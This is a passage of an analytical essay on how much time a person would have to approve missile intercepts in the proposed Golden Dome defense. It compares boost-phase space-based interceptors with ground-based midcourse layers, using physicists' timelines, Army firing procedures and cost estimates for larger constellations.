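An attacker can also build missiles that burn faster. Stein and colleagues put the burn time of Russia's Topol at 186 seconds, but they also model a hypothetical missile that burns for 100. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build one by giving up some payload. According to Wright, Defense Department studies have shown that designers could shorten the burn to less than a minute. Against a missile that fast, a firing solution at 45 seconds would be almost worthless, whether a person or a computer made the decision.

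### Working out the decision time

These times, together with the interceptor's flight, determine how long anyone has to decide:

**decision time = latest useful intercept time − interceptor flight time − time at which a firing solution exists**

The latest intercept and the firing solution are both times on a clock that starts when the missile takes off.

Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds and an interceptor must hit it by 170 seconds. The defense has a firing solution at 60 seconds, which leaves 110 seconds for both the decision and the flight. If the interceptor averages 4 km/s and is 440 km from the meeting point, it needs all 110 seconds to get there, so it must leave at once. An interceptor 320 km away needs 80 seconds, which leaves 30 seconds for the decision. Each extra 4 km of distance reduces the decision time by one second, and an interceptor more than 440 km away will arrive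 too late even if it is launched immediately.

"Distance" here means the gap between the intercept point and where the satellite would have been at that moment had it stayed in orbit. The interceptor's motor has to cover this gap. A satellite in low orbit moves at almost 8 km/s, so it would travel more than 800 km in those 110 seconds without firing its motor.

An interceptor nearly always has some distance to fly to reach the missile. In Wright's example, the interceptors orbit at 300 km and the missile's engines stop at about 200 km, so even an interceptor directly overhead would have to fly 100 km. That takes 25 seconds at 4 km/s and leaves 85 seconds for a decision. An officer in the schematic case could have from zero to 85 seconds, depending on where the satellites were when the missile took off.

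The table compares the case with the physicists' figures. Its distances are the available seconds multiplied by a steady 4 km/s, which makes the rows comparable. They are not the physicists' own estimates of interceptor reach.

| Missile and area defended | Burn time | Firing solution | Latest useful intercept | Seconds for decision and flight | Distance if fired at once | Distance after a 30-second wait |
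|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society: Hwasong-15, without Alaska and the northern states | 289 s | 65 s | 285 s | 220 | 880 km | 760 km |
| American Physical Society: Hwasong-15, all states | 289 s | 65 s | 260 s | 195 | 780 km | 660 km |
| American Physical Society: Hwasong-18, without Alaska and the northern states | about 170 s | 45 s | 165 s | 120 | 480 km | 360 km |
| American Physical Society: Hwasong-18, all states | about 170 s | 45 s | 145 s | 100 | 400 km | 280 km |
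| Wright: solid-fuel missile | 180 s | 45 s | 175 s | 130 | 520 km | 400 km |
| Schematic case | 180 s | 60 s | 170 s | 110 | 440 km | 320 km |

For solid-fuel missiles, the schematic case falls in the middle of the range. Its firing solution comes 15 seconds later than the physicists', which leaves less time to wait before firing. If the solution came at 45 seconds, as theirs does, the interceptor 320 km away could wait 45 seconds instead of 30.

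The time available for a human decision depends heavily on the missile's fuel. Against the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, an interceptor 320 km away could wait 140 seconds before launching under the most lenient deadline, and an officer could do a good deal in that time. The physicists' case against human decisions is therefore strong for solid-fuel missiles but much weaker for North Korea's older liquid-fuel ones. However, Russia and the United States already have solid-fuel missiles that burn for about three minutes, China probably does too, and North Korea is moving toward them.

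### What the schematic case leaves out

Wright gives the distance covered by an interceptor that accelerates steadily and then coasts as *Vt* − *V*²/2*a*, where *V* is the final speed, *a* the acceleration and *t* the flight time. The last term is the distance lost because the interceptor doesn't start at full speed. For a final speed of 4 km/s, the loss is about 54 km at 15 g, equivalent to 14 seconds of flight at full speed, and about 82 km at 10 g, equivalent to 20 seconds.

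The schematic case avoids this problem by using an average speed, but an interceptor that averages 4 km/s must reach a higher top speed. To cover 440 km in 110 seconds, accelerating at 15 g, it must reach about 4.7 km/s. In 80 seconds, the same interceptor would cover about 300 km, a little short of the 320 km in the example. The 30-second wait therefore reduces its range slightly more than the average-speed calculation suggests.

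The American Physical Society group's estimate of an interceptor's reach against the Hwasong-15, about 1,000 km, was generous to the defense. An interceptor flying at a steady 4 km/s for 220 seconds would cover only 880 km, and one that first had to accelerate to that speed at 10 g would cover about 800 km in the same time.

Another problem is that the schematic case assumes the defense knows where the interceptor and the missile will meet. Kleppner and colleagues found that the meeting point could be anywhere in a volume more than 100 km on each side, and that the meeting time could vary by up to 70 seconds. The missile might veer off halfway through its burn, climb more steeply than expected, or turn out to be a slower liquid-fuel model. An interceptor fired toward the middle of that volume has to correct its course as better information arrives.

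A radio signal takes only about a quarter of a second to travel up to a warning satellite in geostationary orbit and back down, but relays, computers and people passing on messages could add much more delay. The 2003 group left communications, command and battle management out of its feasibility calculation, so its 45 seconds includes no time for them.

### What the physicists did and did not conclude

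The American Physical Society group defines "decision time" as any time left after a first estimate of the missile's path. The defense can use it to check whether it has found a long-range missile, another kind of missile or a spoof, to improve the track, or to resolve doubts about its own equipment. Software could do all of these tasks, and the group does not use the term to mean the time available to a person.

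In *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues*, an exchange of letters in *Physics Today*, Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004) wrote of their earlier study, "No human decision is necessarily implied." They described the 30 seconds as an illustration of the safety margin a real system would need. The case with no decision time was a limit that assumed everything worked perfectly, and they thought it unwise to build a system with no margin.

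The 30 seconds is not an estimate of how long an officer needs, and the officer might not get all of it. Lamb says that a system able to fire automatically at 45 seconds would usually need another 30 seconds or more to tell whether the rocket was a long-range missile on an attacking path. According to Wright, the missile travels less than 10 km in altitude and range between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, which reveals little about where it is going. By 75 seconds it has traveled about 70 km, and the first stage of a solid-fuel missile has burned out, so the defense can tell what kind of missile it is facing. If the computers need those 30 seconds to reach a reliable answer, an officer needs more time to approve it.

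The "Decision Time" column in the tables of *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* lists what Stein and colleagues call release time in the text. This is the whole period from the missile's launch until the interceptor starts its motor, including detection, tracking and communication. An entry of 45 seconds therefore leaves less than 45 seconds for a decision.

The physicists calculated whether interceptors could reach a missile in time and how many the United States would need, but not whether people could control the system. When the American Physical Society group writes that interceptors would have to leave "almost automatically", it is describing a defense that fires at the first possible moment. The group also warns that the system would have to distinguish an attack from other events with very high confidence, because interceptors aimed at North Korean missiles would often have to fly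 over China. A person might or might not make that identification more accurate.

Lamb went further in his 2026 talk, saying that a boost-phase system would need significant automation and leave very little time for decisions, and that this would raise the risk of firing by mistake. Stein and colleagues similarly say that their fastest case, in which the interceptor launches 15 seconds after the missile, would leave "functionally no decision time" and might lead the system to attack peaceful space launches or sounding rockets (small rockets that carry scientific instruments).

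Neither Lamb nor Stein and his colleagues say in these passages that all human control is impossible. That conclusion follows only if control means judging each launch while the missile burns, a definition that supporters of rules written in advance reject. Garwin accepted the lack of time but argued that the defense did not need extra time for a human decision. Kleppner and colleagues quote him as writing that "there should be no tactical human decision".

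### Replies that would add seconds

Better sensors are the most promising technical reply, since finding and tracking the missile faster could leave someone more time to decide. Gregory Canavan, who worked on the mathematics of space-based interceptors in the 1990s, argued in 2003 that the next generation of warning satellites could let interceptors launch after 30 seconds, 15 seconds sooner than the physicists' figure for solid-fuel missiles. Stein and colleagues also consider a launch after 15 seconds, which would save 30 seconds but assumes a technological breakthrough and a highly automated command system. They infer from their own modelling that the Congressional Budget Office used a similarly optimistic figure.

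The American Physical Society group concedes that better or more widely distributed sensors, combined with machine learning, might increase the time available. It gives no number because nobody has yet quantified the improvement. The missing estimate is a gap in the critics' case, and the one that newer technology is most likely to affect.

Earlier detection could give an officer time to decide, but little evidence about the rocket's target. Suppose the defense could calculate a firing solution after 15 seconds and an officer then took 30 seconds to decide. The interceptor would leave at 45 seconds, when the physicists say an automatic system could fire, so it would lose no reach. But the officer would have to decide while the rocket was still low and climbing mostly upward. Booz Allen's presenters seemed to argue in 2025 that tracking with artificial intelligence would let their proposed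 interceptors leave very early. Wright replies that this is unlikely to be an effective strategy even if it is possible, because the defense could waste one of its few well-placed interceptors on a harmless rocket.

Michael Levi, then at the Brookings Institution, suggested in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues* (2004) that the defense fire several interceptors as soon as it detected a missile, without waiting to track it. Each would head toward a different possible path, and one would be close enough to correct its course. He estimated that this could save 15 to 20 seconds. Kleppner and colleagues answered that fires, fighter jets and sunlight glinting off clouds would trigger frequent false alarms, and that an enemy could use up the interceptors by launching cheap decoy rockets. Levi was writing about ground-based interceptors, but these objections apply at least as strongly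 to a constellation with only a few interceptors in reach. His proposal also doesn't help a person judge whether to fire, because it saves time by skipping the evidence that person would want to see.

Levi also objected that the physicists had shown only that satellites would see a missile by the time it reached 7 km. He said satellites might see it sooner on a clear day, but did not estimate how many seconds sooner. The physicists replied that an enemy need not attack in good weather, and that a missile below 7 km would not be moving sideways fast enough to stand out from the background.

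Radar could help against some countries. Garwin (2004), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues*, calculated that a radar on an aircraft flying at 12 km could see down to the ground 400 km away, which would add "important tens of seconds". The physicists found that ground- or sea-based radar would do better than their satellites only if it were within 300 km of every possible launch site, which would mean putting it in enemy territory or close to an enemy coast. North Korea is small enough for this disagreement to matter, but missile fields deep inside China or Russia are far beyond such a radar's view.

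A faster interceptor also gains time by shortening the flight. If the interceptor in the schematic case averaged 6 km/s instead of 4, it would cover 440 km in 73 seconds and leave 37 seconds for a decision instead of none. If 4 and 6 km/s are instead the final speeds, and both interceptors accelerate at 15 g, the gain is about 30 seconds. Adding the 15 seconds from Canavan's sensors would give an officer about 45 more seconds, which on paper addresses the lack of decision time in the physicists' timeline.

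The difficulty with faster interceptors is their weight, because they need more fuel and a bigger rocket to carry it. Stein and colleagues use Wright's equations to estimate that a satellite would weigh 715 kg with a 4 km/s interceptor, 1,835 kg with a 6 km/s interceptor and 5,420 kg with an 8 km/s interceptor. Wright estimates that in a constellation whose interceptors must fly up to 510 km, allowing 30 seconds of decision time instead of none raises the required speed from 4.4 to 6.6 km/s and nearly triples each satellite's weight, from 855 to 2,490 kg. If the satellites are farther apart and an interceptor may have to fly 955 km, one that accelerates at 15 g cannot arrive in time after a 30-second wait, whatever its speed.

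Dean Wilkening, another participant in the 2004 debate, favored an interceptor that finished accelerating in 20 seconds instead of 40. Kleppner and colleagues agreed that this interceptor would go farther but said it would release its final stage too early, when less was known about the missile's path, so the final stage would need more fuel. Wilkening also thought the physicists should have assumed that solid-fuel missiles burn for 180 seconds instead of 170. The schematic case already includes those ten extra seconds.

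The defense could also allow a later hit. Booz Allen's proposal covers what the company calls the ascent phase, the short period between burnout, when the engines stop, and the release of warheads and decoys. If that takes 30 seconds, Wright's deadline moves from 175 seconds to 210. Heavy missiles with many warheads can take longer, and Stein and colleagues allow 100 seconds after burnout for Russia's new Sarmat. But by then the warheads have enough speed to reach the United States, and a hit on the vehicle carrying them might only spoil their aim. Wright cites a 2011 Defense Science Board report which found that missiles can release objects within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout, and an attacker who expected interceptors in space would have good reason to release them quickly.

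Several prominent advocates of space-based interceptors make no claim about extra seconds. In 2017, the Heritage Foundation's Michaela Dodge called for interceptors in space and pointed to the growing missile arsenals of North Korea and Iran, according to the summary of Dodge (2017) in *Recommendations for the Next Ballistic Missile Defense-and-Defeat Review*. Those arsenals are a reason to want a defense, but they have no bearing on how soon an interceptor arrives.

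In March 2025, the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance held an hour-long discussion of boost-phase interception with Michael Griffin and Lisa Porter. Griffin had run NASA and later served as the Pentagon's head of research and engineering in Trump's first term. Porter had worked in the intelligence community. In the transcript, *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space* (2025), Griffin strongly supports Trump's order but says that a defender would "almost never" have a shot from space at a long-range missile's booster. He puts the chance at about one percent or less. Porter adds, "This is physics. This is not engineering."

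Griffin didn't show how he got the one percent, and it is unclear whether he meant a single interceptor's chance or the whole constellation's. A large enough constellation could improve the constellation's chance, which is why the physicists describe the problem as one of constellation size. But Griffin had taken part in studies of the idea over 40 years, and he advised against spending money on it. He said that even with Brilliant Pebbles, a design for orbiting interceptors from the late 1980s, most of the shots would have come after the boosters had burned out.

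Griffin would instead use interceptors in orbit against objects in midcourse. Sherman (2025), in *Griffin: Midcourse intercept is low-hanging fruit in costly space-based missile defense*, reports that he still described this as the easier task in September 2025. At the Alliance's event, he said that 15 or 20 minutes of midcourse flight would give about a fifth of the constellation time to pass through the battle area. A person could use some of those minutes to decide, but the defense would again have to tell warheads from decoys, and Griffin doubted that anyone had become much better at that.

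## Layers in which a person has minutes to decide

Most of Golden Dome's weapons would attack missiles after the boost phase, when a person may have minutes to decide. General Guetlein's claim of "100% human-in-the-loop" could therefore be true of most of the system but false of the interceptors in orbit. Liang (2025) reports in *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* that the plan officials showed to industry in August 2025 had three layers of interceptors on land and one in space. One of the land layers, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has been in service since 2004, and the procedure for firing its interceptors has been published by the Army.

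### How soldiers fire a ground-based interceptor

Soldiers run the system from two control rooms, one at Schriever Space Force Base in Colorado and one at Fort Greely in Alaska. The Colorado crew directs the battle and deals with headquarters, while the Alaska crew carries out the engagements. Each room has a crew of five at all times, and either can take over if the other fails. The U.S. Army's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense Operations* (2019) describes an engagement in roughly this order:

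1. Infrared satellites detect a launch and send both crews its time, its location and a predicted point of impact.
2. Forward radars and Navy ships track the missile. If the software calculates that it threatens a defended area, the system goes on alert.
3. The crew checks the launch against criteria that Northern Command wrote in advance. If the launch meets them, the crew director asks the "weapons release authority" for permission to engage.
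4. Northern Command's missile defense officer passes the permission, known as "weapons free", to the Colorado crew. Two crew members in the same room must then unlock the system, one to enter the change and the other to confirm it.
5. The software sends a flight plan to one or more interceptors and launches them at a time it has calculated. It may wait for a sharper radar picture of the warhead.
6. In space, the interceptor releases a kill vehicle, which uses its own sensors to pick out the warhead and steers into it.

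The manual requires a separate weapons-free order for each target, so no interceptor leaves its silo until a person has agreed to attack that missile. This is the kind of human approval that matters for Golden Dome. But the person doesn't choose how many interceptors to launch or exactly when they launch. A plan loaded beforehand sets the minimum number, and the crew can change the allocation if the plan doesn't suit the attack. KUAC's *Greely's missile defense soldiers ready 24/7* describes a rehearsal at Fort Greely in which the crew director reported engaging a missile bound for Los Angeles with two interceptors, one from Alaska and one from California.

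The U.S. Army manual also says engineers designed the fire control software "to operate autonomously". To keep people in the loop, the Army adopted "management by exception", in which the software runs the engagement and the crew steps in where its plan is wrong. Guetlein's range of automation settings is therefore less new than it sounds, because the oldest part of Golden Dome already combines highly automated software with human control.

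The military also uses "human-in-the-loop" for a more limited role. At Vandenberg in California, a small detachment operates a panel of switches that can block launch commands from reaching the interceptors, to prevent accidental firing. When the Missile Defense Agency test-fired an interceptor there in September 2021, the detachment "provided the necessary human-in-the-loop", according to *100th Missile Defense Brigade assists with MDA flight test* (Sheely, 2021). Someone who enables a switch counts as being in the loop even if they haven't judged whether the target is an attacking missile. Guetlein has not said publicly which meaning he intends.

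### Who holds the release authority

The manual doesn't identify the weapons release authority by office, but it is probably the head of Northern Command. General Glen VanHerck, who then held the post, said in 2023 that he was responsible for defending the country against ballistic missiles and that the ground-based interceptors "allow me to do that", according to Breaking Defense's *After confusion, Gen. VanHerck says he has the conn* (2023). He was clearing up confusion about whether that responsibility had moved to Space Command. The crews have also belonged to Northern Command since October 2023, the command announced. Before that, they belonged to Strategic Command and came under Northern Command to fight.

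Still, responsibility for the mission isn't quite the same as authority to release a weapon. One passage in the manual requires crews to keep "commander, USNORTHCOM and the weapons release authority" informed about the stock of interceptors, which suggests they might be two people. Another mentions firing guidance that the President or the Secretary of Defense has approved in advance. The commander probably holds the authority and can delegate it to an officer on duty, since the commander can't always be available. Whoever holds the authority, the approval has to pass through at least three people (the authority, the missile defense officer and the crew director) before two more unlock the system.

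### The minutes available against one missile

The manual's example gives no times. In *Fort Greely Stands Firm in Face of North Korean Threat*, Kimmons wrote only that the interceptors can launch "within minutes" and that the Colorado brigade would relay permission. A rough schedule shows how many minutes a person might have to decide.

Suppose an intercontinental missile burns for 4 minutes and then coasts for 20, so that the midcourse phase ends at minute 24. If the crew can ask for permission at minute 5 and an interceptor needs 10 minutes to reach the meeting point, it must launch by minute 14, which gives the chain of command 9 minutes to decide. The interceptor's flight time is a guess, and each extra minute of flight leaves one less minute to decide. But even a 15-minute flight would leave 4 minutes, which is longer than the entire burn of a solid-fuel missile.

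A commander who wants to fire a second interceptor only after the first has missed has less time to decide. If both need 10 minutes to reach the target, the first would have to leave at minute 4, before the crew could ask for approval. That is one reason to fire two at once, as in the rehearsal. A shorter second flight would allow more time. The Army's crews have tested an interceptor that does not ignite its third stage and releases the kill vehicle earlier, which allows engagements at closer range, according to the U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*. If the second flight took only 5 minutes, the first interceptor could leave at minute 9, and the officer would have 4 minutes to approve it.

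The person also has better evidence than in the boost phase. Once the engines stop, gravity determines the path, so the point of impact can be predicted much more reliably and a satellite launch no longer looks like an attack on Los Angeles. The remaining difficulty is telling the warhead from decoys. Radars, software and the kill vehicle do most of this, so giving the officer extra minutes would help little.

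### Submarines and gliders

A missile from a submarine near the coast has much less distance to cover. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at an angle *θ* travels a distance *R* in √(2*R* tan *θ* / *g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 2,000 km away, that is about 10.6 minutes at 45 degrees and 6.4 minutes on a flatter path at 20 degrees. From 1,000 km away at 20 degrees, it is about 4.5 minutes.

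Ground-based Midcourse Defense probably couldn't help. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, credits it with a demonstrated ability only against missiles with ranges over 3,000 km. THAAD, Patriot or Aegis batteries near the target would have to intercept the missile. If they needed 2 minutes to establish a track and had to fire 2 minutes before impact, an officer would have about six and a half minutes to decide in the first case, two and a half in the second and 30 seconds in the third. A battery commander on alert could decide in two and a half minutes. A request sent up the chain of command to a four-star general might not be answered in time, especially if the missile was aimed at the people who were supposed to answer.

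A hypersonic glider can take as long as a ballistic missile to cross an ocean, but it leaves less time to decide because it flies low and the Earth's curve hides it from ground radars for longer. At an altitude of 40 km, it comes over a radar's horizon about 710 km away and, at 5 km/s, reaches the radar 143 seconds later. If the defense must launch an interceptor a minute before the glider arrives, little more than 80 seconds remain for both tracking and deciding.

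Satellites that follow the glider throughout its flight would restore much of the warning. Prototype satellites observed a hypersonic vehicle in a January 2025 experiment, according to DOT&E. But however early the warning, existing American defenses can engage gliders only in the terminal phase. The Missile Defense Agency and Japan are still developing a weapon for the glide phase. An officer might watch a glider for 20 minutes without knowing which city it would turn toward, then have about a minute when a shot was possible. The sensible course would be to approve the target while it was still far away and let the battery fire when the glider came into range.

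### What a salvo does to approval

The rule of one order per target works well for a single missile but leaves too little time per target in a large attack. If one officer took the targets in turn over the 9 minutes of the example above, each missile would get 54 seconds in an attack of ten, 27 seconds in an attack of twenty, and less than 3 seconds in an attack of two hundred. The officer could save time by approving several tracks in one order, but might then miss a mistake about one of them.

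The existing system has 44 interceptors, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. At two per missile, it could engage 22 missiles, with about 25 seconds for each decision. Human approval looks manageable today partly because the system would run out of interceptors after so few decisions. Golden Dome's planners want many more interceptors, which would let the defense engage more missiles in the same few minutes and leave less time for each decision.

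In a large attack, deciding missile by missile whether to fire may also be a poor use of a person's time. The software assigns interceptors only to the threats it has detected. Under the U.S. Army manual, operators decide, with guidance from headquarters, whether to hold some back for a later wave. That decision depends on intelligence about what the enemy has left, and a commander can make it once for the whole battle. People could therefore still control how interceptors are allocated, even if an attack made it impossible for them to approve every shot.

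Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reports that Lisa Porter, who doubted that interceptors in orbit could catch boosters, also thinks the rest of the defense needs command systems that decide without human input during hypersonic salvos and massed missile attacks. Her conclusion is hard to avoid for an attack of two hundred missiles, at least for individual shots, but it is too strong for one North Korean missile because soldiers already have a working procedure that includes a person. There is little evidence about attacks between those sizes. DOT&E still wants independently accredited simulations that can represent realistic raid sizes, so it is uncertain how large an attack would have to be before people could no longer approve each target.

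### One interceptor, two amounts of time

The Space Force wants its space-based interceptors to work in midcourse and against gliders as well as in the boost phase. The same hardware could serve all three uses, but the time to decide would differ. Against a solid-fuel missile in its boost phase, the decision and the interceptor's flight must fit into roughly 100 to 130 seconds. Against the same missile's warhead a few minutes later, they can take up most of a 20-minute coast. If tracking the warhead takes 2 minutes and an interceptor 1,000 km away flies at 4 km/s, about 14 minutes remain for the decision.

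An officer who took 5 of those minutes to decide would probably lose the interceptor that was best placed at the start, because its satellite would have moved 2,400 km. In a large enough constellation, others would have come within reach, so the officer would have to approve the target and let the software choose the interceptor, as the crews in Colorado and Alaska do now. In the boost phase, there is seldom time to wait for the next satellite, because the missile's engines stop first.

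| Target and weapon | Time for a person, after allowing for tracking and flight | Approval of each target |
|---|---|---|
| One intercontinental missile in midcourse, ground-based interceptor | About 9 minutes | Yes |
| Twenty such missiles | About 27 seconds each | Barely |
| Submarine missile from 2,000 km, battery near the target | 2.5 to 6.5 minutes | Yes, if the battery commander can decide |
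| Glider first seen by a ground radar | Little more than 80 seconds, including tracking | Doubtful |
| One warhead in midcourse, space-based interceptor | Up to about 14 minutes | Yes |
| One solid-fuel missile in boost, space-based interceptor | 0 to 85 seconds in the schematic case | Depends on where the satellites are |

*All times are illustrative calculations from the assumptions given above, except the last, which comes from the schematic boost-phase case.*

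If a person had to approve every shot, the orbital weapons could still work, mainly as midcourse interceptors, provided their sensors could find a cold warhead among decoys as well as a hot rocket plume. They would lose the chance to destroy a missile before it released its warheads. Because a person has much less time to decide in the boost phase than in midcourse, commanders would need separate automation settings for the two phases, even for the same satellite.

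### Statements that fit the ground layers

Guetlein's September claim is plausible for the existing long-range defense. An attack by one or a few missiles from North Korea would leave time for a person to approve each target, and the crews train to do this. The claim is also fairly plausible for the 2028 version, which would mostly connect existing systems. According to CSIS, the replacement for today's interceptor is scheduled for its first flight test in 2029, so the 2028 version would presumably still rely on the current interceptors and their crews. One source told Defense Daily that companies know the 2028 version will be nowhere close to the shield Trump described.

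The "100%" claim is weakest for the other half of the 2028 mission, defending against a decapitation strike. If that strike is a missile from a nearby submarine, the claim holds only if, before launch, the peacetime setting already gives a local commander permission to decide.

In the ground layers, permission to fire doesn't have to come within the milliseconds Major General Piper described. The range Guetlein gave in August, "from none to fully automated", is believable for these layers because the midcourse software could already run most of an engagement alone.

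None of this supports the same claims about a boost-phase shot. Ground crews have minutes to decide because the missile coasts for a long time after burnout, and they ask for permission after data from satellites, radars and ships have begun to converge on where it is going. In the example above, the crew asked at minute 5, two minutes after a solid-fuel missile's engines would have stopped.

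## Human approval of each boost-phase intercept

Human approval of every boost-phase shot would have to fit between the firing solution and the interceptor's launch, whereas ground crews can spread the procedure over several minutes. The United States could lengthen the time before launch by putting more interceptors in orbit, so whether approval is feasible depends on how long a person needs and how much Congress would pay for the extra interceptors.

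### How long an approval takes

An officer has to notice the alert, judge whether the launch is an attack, reach someone with authority to fire if the officer lacks it, and send an order that the satellite will accept.

The military already has a procedure for judging whether a launch is an attack, but it exists to warn leaders, not to fire interceptors. In a 1980 report on false alarms, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described three levels of telephone conference. Officers at the warning centers held a missile display conference when a sensor indicated a possible threat. If doubt remained, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the President.

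Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, wrote that warning crews had three minutes from the first sensor data to give a preliminary assessment. Three minutes is too long for most boost-phase intercepts. The physicists expect satellites to detect a solid-fuel Hwasong-18 about 30 seconds after launch, so a three-minute assessment would end at 210 seconds, 40 seconds after the engines had stopped. For the slower-burning Hwasong-15, the assessment would end at 225 seconds, leaving an interceptor 60 seconds before the most lenient deadline. At 4 km/s, it could travel at most 240 km in that time.

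Crews have also taken longer than three minutes to assess a warning. On November 9, 1979, training software put a large Soviet attack on the warning displays at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. The officers on duty checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded that the alarm was false. Accounts of how long this took range from six to eight minutes. An officer approving a boost-phase shot usually couldn't make the same check, because most launch sites are too far from any American radar. North Korea is a partial exception because the United States has radars in Japan.

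Approval in the boost phase would therefore need a much shorter procedure, in which one officer with delegated authority is already at a console. People trained to act on a single clear prompt can be very quick. When two airliners are about to collide, a system called TCAS instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The Federal Aviation Administration's guide to TCAS assumes that a pilot begins the maneuver within five seconds of the first instruction and within two and a half seconds of a later change. But pilots learn to follow the instruction, even over an air traffic controller's conflicting one, without deciding whether the other aircraft is really there.

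Launching a weapon takes longer because the crew has to check that the order is genuine. Blair estimated that a Minuteman crew would launch about a minute after receiving an order. An armed satellite would need a similar check, though computers could do most of it.

One officer acting alone would plausibly take somewhere between the pilot's five seconds and the warning crew's three minutes. If the officer takes 5 seconds to absorb the alert, 10 to compare it with a list of announced space launches, 10 to consider what else is happening that day, and 5 to give the order, the total is 30 seconds without a telephone call. A 25-word report to a superior takes about 10 seconds to speak, and a call that includes a question and an answer could double the total to a minute.

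Satellites would first detect the missile 15 or 20 seconds before the firing solution exists, and the officer could start assessing the launch then. If the system waited 30 seconds after the firing solution, the officer would have 45 or 50 seconds from the first alert, though with little evidence at the start.

### The price of waiting

An interceptor can defend launch sites within a circle whose radius is its reach, which equals its speed multiplied by the seconds left for flight. The area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, so the number of interceptors needed to keep a region covered grows roughly as one over the reach squared. If *T* is the time available for the decision and the flight together, and *d* is the time spent deciding, the constellation has to grow by a factor of

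**(*T* / (*T* − *d*))²**

In the schematic case, *T* is 110 seconds. With no delay, an interceptor reaches 440 km. A 30-second wait cuts the reach to 320 km and requires about 1.9 times as many interceptors, while a 60-second wait cuts it to 200 km and requires about 4.8 times as many. Each further second of delay adds more interceptors than the one before. The first second adds about 2 percent to the original constellation, and the sixty-first adds about 4 percent to one already nearly five times as large.

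These factors are slightly too low because the formula ignores the interceptors' height above the meeting point. If they orbit 100 km above it, as in Wright's example, they must use part of their reach to descend, which raises the factors to 2.0 and 6.1.

The American Physical Society group worked out the effect in more detail for North Korean missiles:

| Attack | Interceptors, fired at once | Interceptors, after 30 seconds to decide | Growth |
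|---|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 | 1.25 times |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 | 1.4 times |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 | 1.4 times |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 | 2.25 times |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 | 2.25 times |

These figures are minimums because they assume that every interceptor works and that Alaska and the northern states are left undefended. The simple formula gives factors of about 1.3 for the liquid-fuel missile and 1.8 for the solid-fuel one. It underestimates the factor for the solid-fuel missile partly because it ignores the interceptor's acceleration time, which takes up a larger share of a short flight.

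The group also estimated costs, using prices from the National Research Council's 2012 study. An interceptor and the satellite that houses it would weigh about 0.6 tonnes, and each tonne would cost $32 million to $54 million to build and launch. At those prices, allowing 30 seconds to decide whether to intercept one Hwasong-15 would require 100 more interceptors and cost $2 billion to $3 billion. Allowing the same time for ten Hwasong-18s would require 20,000 more interceptors and cost roughly $380 billion to $650 billion, not counting replacements.

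Cheaper rockets have lowered such estimates. In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office reported that lower launch prices would cut the 20-year cost of the cheapest constellation it examined from $264 billion to $161 billion, and of the most expensive from $831 billion to $542 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome's need for more SBIs may moot savings from lower launch* (2025). But little is left to save on launches, which account for less than 5 percent of the interceptor layer's cost in the budget office's larger 2026 estimate. Companies would have to build much cheaper satellites to make a longer wait affordable.

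That estimate, quoted in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*, puts the cost of 7,800 satellites, which would engage ten missiles, at $743 billion over 20 years. Each satellite costs $22 million on average and lasts about five years before air resistance brings it down, so the United States would have to buy roughly 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit over that period. It would also have to keep replacing any satellites it added to allow more time for a decision.

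The budget office says the number of satellites depends partly on how quickly the interceptors can launch. Stein and colleagues infer that it assumed a launch about 15 seconds after the missile's. If so, and if the interceptor had to arrive within 170 seconds of the missile's launch, *T* would be 155 seconds, and a 30-second wait would make the constellation about 1.5 times as large, at 12,000 satellites. The extra cost would be around $400 billion if every expense grew in proportion, but that is probably too high because development costs would stay much the same.

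Delaying an interceptor's launch adds relatively little cost when the target missile burns slowly. In Stein and colleagues' model, waiting 45 seconds instead of 30 to launch a 4 km/s interceptor adds only 260 interceptors to a constellation aimed at Russia's Sarmat, which initially cost about $1.1 billion. This assumes that a hit is still useful 100 seconds after burnout. Against the 110 solid-fuel missiles that China's densest silo field could hold, the same delay adds nearly 5,700 interceptors, which cost $24 billion initially and $5 billion a year to sustain. Extending the formula to a further 30 seconds of delay raises the Chinese case from 33,000 interceptors to about 51,000 and adds another $79 billion to the initial cost. Stein and colleagues assume very cheap interceptors, and only one for each missile.

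Designers could instead spend the money on faster interceptors. *Alternatives for Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Arthur and Samanta Roy, 2004), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, groups detection, tracking and the decision to fire into one "commit" stage. It considers commit times from zero, which it calls an unachievable ideal, to 90 seconds, and estimates that satellites could support about 60. That would leave about 15 seconds between the physicists' firing solution and the interceptor's launch against a solid-fuel missile. Against a liquid-fuel missile, the interceptor would have to launch 5 seconds before the firing solution existed.

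### Waiting without paying for it

The Pentagon would have to decide how much time to allow for approval when it sized the constellation, years before an officer needed that time. It might buy only enough interceptors to cover every launch site with automatic fire, and a commander might later require full human approval in peacetime. If approval took 30 seconds, each interceptor's reach would fall to 320 km while the spacing between interceptors stayed the same, so only about half to two-thirds of launches would have an interceptor in reach. With a 60-second approval, the share would fall to between a fifth and a quarter. Overlapping coverage would improve these figures somewhat.

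General Guetlein's peacetime setting could therefore work exactly as he described and still leave a good chance that no interceptor would reach a surprise missile, even if an officer approved the intercept. To avoid this, the program would need to buy a constellation sized to allow time for human approval, although commanders meant to use automation in a war.

Guetlein has not said publicly that the program will do so. In July 2025, Liang reports, he was already asking, "Can I build enough satellites to get after the threat?" Requiring human approval would make that harder, and a program office looking for savings could plan for fewer satellites by assuming a faster decision.

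### Whether the officer could exercise judgment

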